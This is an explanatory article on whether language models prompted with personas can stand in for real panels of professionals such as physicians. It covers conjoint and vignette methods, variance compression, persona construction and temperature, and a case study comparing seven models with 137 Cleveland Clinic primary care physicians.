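# Language models simulating professional survey panels

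## Professional panels, vignettes and simulated respondents

A simulated professional panel is a set of survey answers that a language model produces while playing members of an occupation, such as doctors, judges or forecasters. The researcher gives the model a persona (say, a 52-year-old family doctor with twenty years in rural practice) and then the survey question. After repeating this with many personas, the researcher treats the answers as if each came from a different person. Researchers hope these answers can stand in for those of a real panel of professionals.

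Researchers survey professionals mostly to learn how they weigh competing considerations. A medical guideline can include both the fact that a treatment prolongs life and the rule that a competent patient may refuse it, but it rarely specifies how hard a doctor should press a hesitant patient when the expected gain is two years, or two months. Practitioners settle such cases by judgement, and a researcher who observes enough of their choices can infer a value profile, which is the relative weights they give to the competing values.

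Those choices are hard to collect because some specialties have only a few hundred members in a whole country, and an hour of a surgeon's or a judge's time is expensive. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) points out that even surveys of the general public suffer from rising costs and falling response rates. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the sampled panel members answered, but the cumulative response rate drops to 3% after counting the people who ignored the original recruitment or later left the panel. A pollster can keep recruiting from a population of millions, but a researcher surveying kidney specialists may run out of people to ask.

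### From a written case to an AMCE

The usual method is the vignette study, in which respondents judge short written cases whose details the researcher controls. In a well-known 1986 study, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of respondents thought this was unfair or very unfair.

A factorial design varies several details of a vignette and covers their combinations, so that researchers can separate the effect of each detail. In a 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning applied this design to the shovel story with GPT-4. They combined four new prices, from $16 to $100, with six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. Larger price increases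 generally drew harsher ratings, and personas on the left were more critical than those on the right. Simulation allowed the researchers to assign each persona's politics, which they could not do with human respondents. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, which no one would expect of 100 people.

A conjoint experiment asks respondents to choose between options built from randomly varied attributes. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* that the method spread through political science after work by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues in 2014. Its standard result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how much changing one attribute shifts the probability that respondents choose an option, averaged over the other attributes.

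In an invented example of the calculation, physicians must give the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients. Each patient is either 50 or 80 years old and has either a 60% or a 30% chance of surviving with intensive care. A computer picks each patient's age and chance of survival at random, with both values equally likely, and the physicians decide many such pairs. The table gives the share of appearances in which each kind of patient got the bed.

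| | 60% chance of survival | 30% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 75% | 45% |
| Age 80 | 50% | 30% |

Patients with the better chance got the bed in 62.5% of their appearances (the average of 75 and 50), and patients with the worse chance in 37.5% (the average of 45 and 30). The AMCE of the better chance is the difference, 25 percentage points or 0.25. The same arithmetic along the rows gives 60% for the younger patients and 40% for the older, so the AMCE of being 50 instead of 80 is 0.20. In general,

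$$\text{AMCE}(a_1, a_0) = \mu(a_1) - \mu(a_0),$$

where $\mu(a)$, the marginal mean, is the average choice share of options with attribute level $a$, whatever their other attributes and whatever the rival option looks like.

Averaging can hide differences between patients and between physicians. In the table, a better chance of survival adds 30 points for a patient of 50 but only 20 for a patient of 80, and the average of 25 doesn't show this difference. If half of the physicians always favoured the younger patient and the other half always favoured the older one, the AMCE of age would be zero, the same as in a panel that ignored age, even though these are very different findings for a study of professional values.

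### Where simulated respondents came from

Two papers that circulated in 2022 and 2023 popularised the idea of filling a survey with simulated people. In *Out of One, Many* (2022, journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in human groups. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and let the model complete a sentence about that person's vote. The average probability of a 2016 vote for Donald Trump across this "silicon sample" was 0.432, compared with a share of 0.477 among the human respondents. They did not claim that the model could simulate a particular individual. Horton and his co-authors came from economics, where theorists have long deduced the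 behaviour of an idealised *Homo economicus*. They proposed a *Homo silicus*, a model that the researcher gives preferences and information and then places in a scenario, chiefly as a cheap way to pilot experiments before running them on people. Because a model might recite a famous study from its training data, a problem now known as contamination, they also reran the shovel vignette in ten other languages and with other goods and events.

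Later tests were less favourable. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as each of 7,530 real survey respondents, rating their feelings towards social and political groups from 0 to 100. The averages came close to the human ones, but the answers varied less. When the researchers related the ratings to age, party and other characteristics, 48% of the resulting coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, supplied far more detail about each person, giving each "digital twin" its human counterpart's answers to over 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, run mainly on GPT-4.1, the correlation between the twins' answers and their human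 counterparts' averaged only 0.20.

Studies of newer models still disagree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models by fitting a statistical model to each set of simulated respondents and using it to predict the answers of real ones. For 20 of the 37, the predictions were worse than guessing the human average every time. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported for the Pew Research Center that simulated surveys estimate American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. By contrast, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, were cautiously favourable after testing four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Several of their samples preserved much of the ranking of European age and education groups by general attitude to AI, although the models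 did worse on concrete uses of AI at work.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers did not all want the same thing from the models, and a model can do one task well and another badly. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, models can predict the aggregate effect of an experimental treatment, but personas explain little of the variation between individuals.

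### What it means for two panels to agree

It helps to separate eight ways in which a simulated panel can match a real one.

| Level | What has to match | A usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | The mean rating, or the share choosing an option | Difference in means |
| Ranking of items | The order of importance | Rank correlation |
| Direction of effects | Which way an attribute pushes choices | Share of AMCEs with the same sign |
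| Size of effects | How far it pushes them | Typical gap between AMCEs |
| Spread | How much respondents differ from one another | Ratio of standard deviations |
| Subgroup differences | The gap between, say, surgeons and internists | Means or AMCEs for each group |
| Joint pattern of choices | Which combinations of attributes win | Distance between the distributions of chosen options |
| Individual respondents | Each person's own answers | Correlation or agreement across matched pairs |

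The list runs roughly from easy to hard, and Hung and colleagues, who tested simulated respondents in conjoint experiments, also treat the individual match as the strictest test. But passing a harder test does not guarantee passing the easier ones, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues stress that success at one kind of agreement does not imply success at another. In their results, Claude had the smallest error respondent by respondent, while other models sometimes came closer to the spread of the human answers.

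A simulated panel can match the average of a real panel but understate its spread. Suppose five physicians rate, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), whether they would tell a patient a grave diagnosis against the family's wishes. They answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, while the simulated panel answers 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both means are 4, but the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is 2.55 in the real panel and 0.71 in the simulated one, just over a quarter as large. This variance compression changes the finding, because it makes a deeply split panel look like a group of moderates who would mostly decide case by case. Peng and colleagues found a smaller spread among the twins than among the humans for 154 of their 164 outcomes.

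Restoring the spread would not be enough. If the simulated panel answered 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1, with the respondents in the same order, its mean and standard deviation would match the real panel's, but every physician with a firm view would be given the opposite one. That would not matter to a researcher who wanted only the overall distribution, but one who wanted to know whether older physicians disclose more often would get the answer backwards.

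Even at the level of individuals, simulated answers can be judged on how close they are to the real ones or on whether they put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both, and personas with richer information 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, so both sets are equally accurate, but only the richer personas put the two people in the right order. Accuracy figures can also make the simulation seem better than it is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, and answers drawn at random scored 0.629.

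Effect sizes need similar care because the effects are usually small. Hung and colleagues cite a review of 15 much-cited conjoint experiments in which the median AMCE was 0.05, far below those in the intensive-care example. A simulated panel that is typically off by five percentage points may therefore get the direction of most effects right and still be wrong by as much as the effect it is meant to estimate.

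### Why professionals are a special case

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns the general public. Professionals should be easier to simulate in one respect, because they share training and much of what they learned exists as text, such as textbooks, guidelines, court rulings and exam questions. A model that has learned the guideline on blood pressure will often answer as a doctor would, because the doctor has learned it too. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 45 models on 20 sets of human responses and found that a model's skill at simulating people correlated strongly (0.939) with its score on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning.

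Survey panels are most useful for questions on which competent professionals differ, since anyone can look up what a guideline recommends. The same comparison is discouraging for these questions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match to the human distribution and 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly over the options. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved the match on questions where people largely agree and worsened it on questions where they are divided.

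A simulated panel that leans too heavily towards the most common answer will be less accurate on contested questions than on consensus ones. Suppose 90% of physicians would treat and 10% would wait. A simulated panel that unanimously treats is off by 10 percentage points, while an evenly split panel is off by 40. If 60% would treat and 40% would wait, the unanimous panel is off by 40 points and the evenly split panel by only 10. A validation study made up mostly of consensus questions would therefore find the simulation accurate but provide very little evidence about its accuracy on contested ones.

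Personas may help less in simulating professional panels than they do in election surveys. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 matched the reported 2020 vote of strong partisans 97% of the time, but that of pure independents only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A backstory that states strong party loyalty nearly determines the vote. "A kidney specialist with twenty years' experience" is more like the independent's backstory, because it describes what the panel members have in common and leaves out whatever divides them.

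Simulated professionals may also perform unrealistically well. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions where their human counterparts did not. They failed to reproduce people's tendency to stick with a default option in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the classic result was in the training data. If the same patterns hold in medicine, simulated doctors will follow guidelines more faithfully than real doctors do, except in vignettes whose human results are already published.

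## How a model is made to answer as a professional

A researcher assembles a simulated panel in much the same order as a real one. They first decide whom the panel should represent, for example all family physicians in one country. They then write a persona for each simulated respondent, give the model that persona and the survey questions, and collect one or more answers. A program extracts the answers from the model's text, and the researcher aggregates them into shares, means or average marginal component effects (AMCEs).

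An invented prompt for one simulated physician might read:

> You are a family physician. You are 52 years old and have practised for 23 years, the last 15 of them in a rural clinic.
>
> A 78-year-old patient with heart failure declines a treatment that would probably prolong her life by six months. She understands the consequences. How hard would you press her to reconsider, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (as hard as I can)?
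>
> Reply only in this form: {"answer": number}

Deleting the first paragraph gives the no-persona control.

The later steps involve many small decisions. *Plausible but Not Valid*, which tested 37 models against 263 Lithuanian employees, sent all 68 questions in a single request. The researchers told the models to use the full scale because several had kept to its midpoint in pilot runs. Their program removed stray formatting and repeated a request when the reply was unusable. When they split the questionnaire into 12 requests, Llama 4 Maverick's answers shifted by a standardised difference of up to 1.26, a very large effect by the conventions of psychology. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four such decisions: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and how the scales are presented. Researchers could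 reasonably make each decision differently and get different panels.

Some researchers don't simulate individual respondents. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentage of a whole group that would choose each option, and found this more accurate than using the probability the model assigned to each option. But this method produces a forecast about the panel as a whole, so it can't show which views go together in the same person.

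### Where the personas come from

A persona can contain anything from a job title to the transcript of a long interview, and researchers can also retrain the model itself.

| Method | Data needed from people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic role ("You are a kidney specialist") | None | Every respondent has the same prompt |
| Attributes drawn separately from published tables | Totals for each attribute | Loses the links between attributes |
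| One persona per real respondent | Each person's background | Background may say little about contested opinions |
| Earlier answers or an interview | Up to several hours per person | Helps mainly on related questions |
| Fine-tuning on survey data | Answers from many people | Can widen the spread without telling people apart |

A model given only a generic role has little basis for varying its answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), which used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, measured the variety of answers by their entropy, which is highest when respondents use all options equally often. Without a persona, entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 among real people, and 60% of the simulated answers fell on the midpoint. Giving the model a respondent's answers to one other questionnaire raised entropy to 2.01 bits.

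Drawing attributes from published tables gives more varied personas, but such tables often list each attribute separately. Suppose that 30% of a country's surgeons are under 40 and half have more than 20 years' experience. If a program draws the two attributes independently, 15% of its surgeon personas (0.30 × 0.50) will be under 40 with more than 20 years' experience, though hardly any real surgeons are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give a similar example of a person who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance.

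A consistency check would remove impossible profiles but miss plausible combinations that appear too often. If women make up most of a country's paediatricians and few of its orthopaedic surgeons, drawing sex and specialty independently will still give both specialties the same proportion of women. The totals for sex and specialty would both be right, but every comparison between specialties would rest on the wrong mix of people. One solution is to draw attributes in sequence, each conditional on the ones before it. *MatrAIx* (2026), a large collection of personas, drew education conditional on age, for instance, and ruled out incompatible combinations. Copying the complete profile of each real respondent avoids the problem.

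Asking the model to invent the panel is riskier. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models had to describe people, 50.5% of them women. Four produced at least 96.9% women. Li and colleagues found that model-written detail also distorts the answers. They started with personas drawn from joint census data and had models add more and more about each person's life and views. With Llama 3.1 70B, the added detail moved the simulated 2024 American election further from the real result, until every state voted Democratic.

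### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand respondents

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the draw follows these probabilities. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Temperatures below 1 make the most likely option even more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Suppose the simulated physician above would answer 6 with a probability of 97%, 5 with 2% and 4 with 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 80%, 12% and 8%. Most answers are still 6, but the mean drops from 5.96 to 5.72, so a setting meant to adjust the spread also changes the average opinion. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*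 (2026) reports this side effect in real surveys, where lowering the temperature increased the error under every prompting method.

A thousand draws from this physician would estimate the model's own probabilities precisely but provide no information about a second physician, so a margin of error calculated from 1,000 "respondents" would be meaningless for the profession. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes the variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret a question differently. In that study, the model's answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2.

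Even where a higher temperature produces variety, it is not the kind found among real respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated Americans with the real respondents to three surveys on political questions. The simulated respondents followed their party too closely, so their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in the human samples. Raising the temperature, asking for diversity or adding a backstory weakened these correlations, but mainly because each persona answered more randomly. In a survey that most participants had repeated after ten days, these methods reduced the consistency of Qwen3.8-27B's repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

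The researchers then gave each persona invented but fixed traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and specific disagreements with their party. On the same survey, these personas were 95% as consistent as humans, and their correlations were about as realistic as those from the noisier methods. The error was still larger than the difference between two human samples. A medical version might fix each physician's tolerance of risk or deference to families, but its designers would first have to find out how common such attitudes are.

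### What compresses the variance

Some compression is to be expected from any method that predicts answers from a profile. Variation in real answers has two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid P]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the answer and $P$ the persona. The first term is the variation between the typical answers of different profiles, and the second is the variation among people who share a profile. A model that always gives the typical answer for the profile reproduces only the first. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, estimated that term for 14,000 Europeans and 15 attitude questions, and it came to 19.2% of the variance. Perfect predictions of the typical answer would therefore have a standard deviation of only 44% of the human one (the square root of 0.192). This isn't peculiar to language models. In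 *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, preserved less of the human variance than the language models did (a ratio of 0.72 compared with 0.84 to 0.85).

The language models that Suchecki and Florès tested also exaggerated the variation between personas. It equaled 61.7% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about three times the human figure, and 46.8% with GPT-5-mini, about two and a half times. Repeating the same prompt produced only 12% of the human variation that personas don't explain. The overall spread of a simulated panel can therefore look fairly realistic because the two errors partly offset each other. If professional panels behave in the same way, simulated surgeons and internists will disagree too much with each other and too little within their own specialty.

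*The Average Patient* (2026) traces the problem to single answers. The study gave 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the role of a person with depression of a stated severity and a standard questionnaire on nine symptoms. Real people with the same total score have different symptoms: one sleeps badly, another feels worthless. In the upper range of scores, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% for real respondents with the same totals. The researchers explain this with an "information budget",

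$$H(X) \le H(P) + \sum_k H(X_k \mid P),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $X$ the completed questionnaire and $X_k$ the answer to question $k$. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because single answers are random. A persona that names one of four severities supplies at most 2 bits, and the single answers were highly predictable, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits compared with 1.15 to 1.51 among real respondents.

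Later experiments come close to isolating the mechanism. Adding a biography raised the variety of the answers from 16% to only 23% of the human level, in the median of seven models, so most of the new information did not affect the answers. Giving the model a real person's symptoms as private background worked much better, and in simulated interviews it restored half to two thirds of the variety in those symptom profiles. Adding random noise could make the simulated patients as varied as real ones, but it nearly destroyed the realistic pattern of which symptoms occur together.

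It is less certain why single answers are so predictable, but the best evidence points to instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, using mediation analysis to separate the ways it affected the simulation score. Tuning raised the score by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making the answers less varied. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read option probabilities from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages.

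Other explanations are conjecture. Suchecki and Florès find it plausible that training on human ratings of answers caused the compression in their two models, but say the evidence does not establish this. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* that training texts contain mostly moderate views and that safety measures filter out extreme ones, but they tested neither idea.

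### Do richer personas help?

The broadest evidence on personas comes from people who were not answering as professionals. Researchers have also tested personas on simulated physicians, forecasters and risk experts, but those studies are far smaller.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four public datasets of ordinary survey and experiment participants. They subtracted the human average for each question from both the real and the simulated answers, then measured how much of the remaining variation the model could explain. Without this step, if nearly all physicians gave answers close to an average of 5, a model that always answered 5 would look accurate even though it used no information about individual respondents.

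In 18 of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in participants' answers with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic information and 4.44% with the participant's full record of earlier survey answers. Richer personas clearly helped, but the model still explained little of the variance. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, at 2.19% to 3.44%. In all four datasets, predicting that each participant would give the average answer of the others was more accurate than using the language model.

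People's answers are partly random, so no method could explain 100% of the variation. To estimate how much could be explained, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Stable differences made up 61.2% of the variation, and GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28%. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, such as when someone strongly favours one policy but not another. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.35% of the variation, so the personas contained more usable information than the model extracted, although the regression also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

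Fine-tuning also made models better at matching the spread of a group's answers, but not at predicting how individuals differ. After Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on survey answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences as before. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a more favourable result for SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on answers from many experiments, which matched the distribution of answers in new studies 26% better than its base model. But Ahn and colleagues found that SOCRATES explained only 1.83% of individual variation in new studies, almost the same as an untuned GPT-4o-mini.

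*Plausible but Not Valid* added information to the persona step by step. Its human respondents worked in many sectors and a third were managers, so they were not a panel from one profession either. The researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on a combination of measures, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and the differences between groups. On average across the 37 models, a full profile of 11 fields scored 0.18 higher than no profile. Age and gender alone gave 0.67, but adding job role and education lowered the score to 0.61, and the full profile gave 0.70. Adding a description of recent changes at the person's workplace made almost no difference.

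The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.824 after the researchers fitted it to other employees. The real answers of the people whose profiles the models received scored 0.886. Giving the copula the same 11 profile fields did not improve it in cross-validation, which suggests the profiles contained little information that any method could use. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also found that respondents simulated by copulas covered the range of real ones better than those simulated by language models, at every temperature and reasoning effort tested.

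Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the gap of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. A model may therefore reproduce the typical difference between two occupational groups without reproducing the disagreement within each.

### When more information did improve the match

The strongest evidence for rich personas comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave the model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

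| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The improvement can't come only from giving typical answers, because the combined persona beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. It also reduced the compression, raising the standard deviation from 70% to 87% of the human one. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise found that accuracy increased as profiles became more complete, although each addition helped less than the one before.

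The disagreement with Ahn and colleagues comes partly from the use of different measures. A few per cent of explained variation and a 12-point gain in accuracy sound further apart than they are because they are on different scales. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social and political attitudes from interviews and surveys on related subjects. They removed questions that duplicated the target, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Many of the questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed came from new experiments that had little connection to the earlier records. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the model captured far more of the individual variation on policy questions (13.4 percentage points) than on the rest (0.4).

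The economic games in the study by Park and colleagues support this explanation. The same rich personas did not improve predictions of how people would divide or invest real money, perhaps because an interview about someone's life and opinions does not reveal how they would make these choices. The newer model might also have helped, and no study has yet compared the two designs using the same model and questions.

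For a professional panel, this suggests asking physicians about earlier cases that resemble the new ones, since more biographical detail is unlikely to help much. But researchers would then have to recruit physicians, which was the original difficulty. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and they recommend such data for simulations that will serve many purposes. A researcher with a single questionnaire could use the same time to ask each kidney specialist the questions directly.

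## 137 simulated primary care physicians ranking preventive services

Primary care physicians rarely have time for every preventive service that guidelines recommend, such as cancer screening or help with quitting smoking. Providing them all would take an estimated seven hours a day. *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* (Zhang, Rothberg and colleagues, 2020) surveyed family and internal medicine physicians at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American health system, to find out which services they prioritize. All 241 were invited in spring 2017, and 137 completed the survey. Another team later put the same questions to language models, which allows a comparison between a simulated panel and a real one from a single profession.

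### The original survey

Each simulated physician considered two invented patients. One was a 50-year-old white woman with high blood pressure, poorly controlled diabetes, high cholesterol and obesity, who smoked and had a close relative with breast cancer. The other was a 45-year-old black man with similar problems but no diabetes, whose close relative had colorectal cancer. There were two scenarios for each patient, a 40-minute first appointment and a 20-minute visit for a minor illness with five minutes left for prevention.

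For each of these four scenarios, the physicians rated 13 services for the woman or 12 for the man, from 1 (definitely not discuss in this visit) to 5 (definitely discuss), then picked the three most important. In the long visit, they wanted to discuss almost everything. With only five minutes, the median physician gave a rating of 4 or 5 to five services for the woman and four for the man. Most put blood pressure control and quitting smoking in their top three but disagreed on the rest, and only 36% chose the same top three for the woman.

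Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each service would lengthen each patient's life, using a previously published mathematical model. Diet and exercise, blood pressure control and weight loss would each give the woman about two more years. Quitting smoking would give the man almost five more years, and losing weight would give him 2.5. But for the short visit, only 35% of physicians put diet, exercise or weight loss in their top three for either patient.

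### Seven models and 2,877 completed surveys

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave the survey to seven models available in 2025: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of these were small, cheap versions even then, and newer models have overtaken all of them. The researchers wrote 137 personas, each stating a physician's sex, age, years in practice, working hours and type of practice. They drew each attribute from the totals that Zhang and colleagues had published.

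Each of the seven models completed the survey as each of the 137 personas under three prompt formats (one paragraph, bullet points and a mixture), which produced 2,877 surveys. The prompt gave the date as May 2017 and told the model to follow the guidelines of that time. The format made little difference, so the figures below come from the mixed format.

The simulated physicians reacted to the shorter visit much as the real ones did. Across the seven models and the physicians, the median number of services rated 4 or 5 fell from 11.5 to 4 for the woman and from 9 to 4 for the man.

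### How close the rankings were

To compare the order of the services, Avnat and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of services and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of service $i$. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The mean over the 28 comparisons (seven models in four scenarios) was 0.83, and the range was 0.48 to 0.99. With 12 services, a correlation of 0.83 means that a service typically sits about two places away from its position in the physicians' ranking. At 0.48 it sits three and a half places away.

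Much of the physicians' order is the same for both patients. Ten services apply to both the woman and the man. Ranked by the physicians' published mean ratings, the woman's list correlates with the man's at 0.91 for the long visit and 0.86 for the short one. The models' median correlations with the physicians were 0.91 and 0.82. The comparison is rough because the models had to rank all 12 or 13 services, but it suggests that someone who mixed up the two patients would have matched the physicians about as well as the typical model did. The high correlations are therefore stronger evidence that the models reproduced the usual priorities in primary care than that they adjusted their rankings to a particular patient's risks as a physician would.

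### Settled and divided questions

Avnat and colleagues also asked whether the models matched the physicians equally well on services the physicians agreed about and services they disagreed about. They counted the physicians as agreeing on a service if at least 75% or at most 25% of them rated it 4 or 5, and as disagreeing otherwise.

| Scenario | Settled services | Matches | Divided services | Matches |
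|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long visit | 9 | 63 of 63 | 4 | 6 of 28 |
| Woman, short visit | 7 | 40 of 49 | 6 | 9 of 42 |
| Man, long visit | 8 | 54 of 56 | 4 | 4 of 28 |
| Man, short visit | 6 | 40 of 42 | 6 | 11 of 42 |
| All | 30 | 197 of 210 (94%) | 20 | 30 of 140 (21%) |

The denominators count comparisons between a model and the real physicians, not individual physicians or completed surveys. The four scenarios contain 50 ratings of a service, 30 settled and 20 divided, and each of the seven models is compared once on each rating, which gives 30 × 7 = 210 and 20 × 7 = 140 comparisons. Each comparison reduces a model's 137 simulated physicians to a single share, such as the percentage who would discuss diet with the woman in the short visit. The paper describes the measure in more than one way, but the totals make sense only if a match means that this share fell in the same range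 as the real physicians' share.

On this reading, the 21% is how often a model's simulated physicians were split on a service that had split the real physicians. In the other 110 comparisons on those services, at least three quarters of the simulated physicians gave the same verdict. Even if all 13 misses on settled services are counted as splits, the simulated panels were divided in at most 43 of 350 comparisons (12%), while the real physicians were divided on 20 of 50 services (40%).

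A panel that unanimously followed the physicians' majority would score 100% on the settled services and 0% on the divided ones, and the models came fairly close to this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a similar result for ethical cases, where the models' certainty did not correspond to how much physicians disagreed. Pooling all 350 comparisons would have given a match of 65% and hidden the difference between settled and divided services.

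In the short visit, the simulated physicians gave diet, exercise and weight loss high ratings less often than the real physicians did. In the long visit, 84% to 94% of physicians rated these services 4 or 5, so they counted as settled, but in the short visit physicians were divided on them. Avnat and colleagues compared five such cases (diet and exercise for both patients, and weight loss for the man). On average, 38% of the physicians (52 of 137) gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 8.8% of the simulated ones (12 of 137). The counts in their supplement differ widely between models.

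| Panel | Average share giving a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Real physicians | 38.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% |

A researcher who used DeepSeek-V3 would conclude that no physician discusses diet or exercise in a short visit, while one who used GPT-5-mini would at least learn that a substantial minority does. The comparison also seems to omit a case. Zhang and colleagues' percentages put seven services in the divided range for the woman's short visit, but Avnat and colleagues counted six. The missing one may be weight loss, which 45% of physicians rated 4 or 5 and which is not among the five cases.

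### Less than half the spread

The standard deviations of the ratings show the same problem without any cut-offs. The figures below are medians over the services in each scenario.

| Scenario | Physicians | Simulated physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long visit | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Woman, short visit | 1.39 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Man, long visit | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Man, short visit | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

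If people spread their answers evenly over all five ratings, the standard deviation would be 1.41. The physicians' standard deviation for the woman's short visit is almost as high, at 1.39, so on a typical service some would definitely raise the subject, some definitely would not, and the rest fell in between. The simulation's 0.55 is close to the 0.50 that results when half the panel gives one rating and half gives the next one up. The simulation thus shows only minor differences of emphasis among physicians who have no shared rule.

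The error would also affect a researcher who used the simulated panel only to plan a real survey. The number of respondents needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.39, the researcher needs about 119 physicians to estimate a mean rating to within a quarter of a point with 95% confidence. Using the simulated figure of 0.55, the researcher would calculate that 19 are enough.

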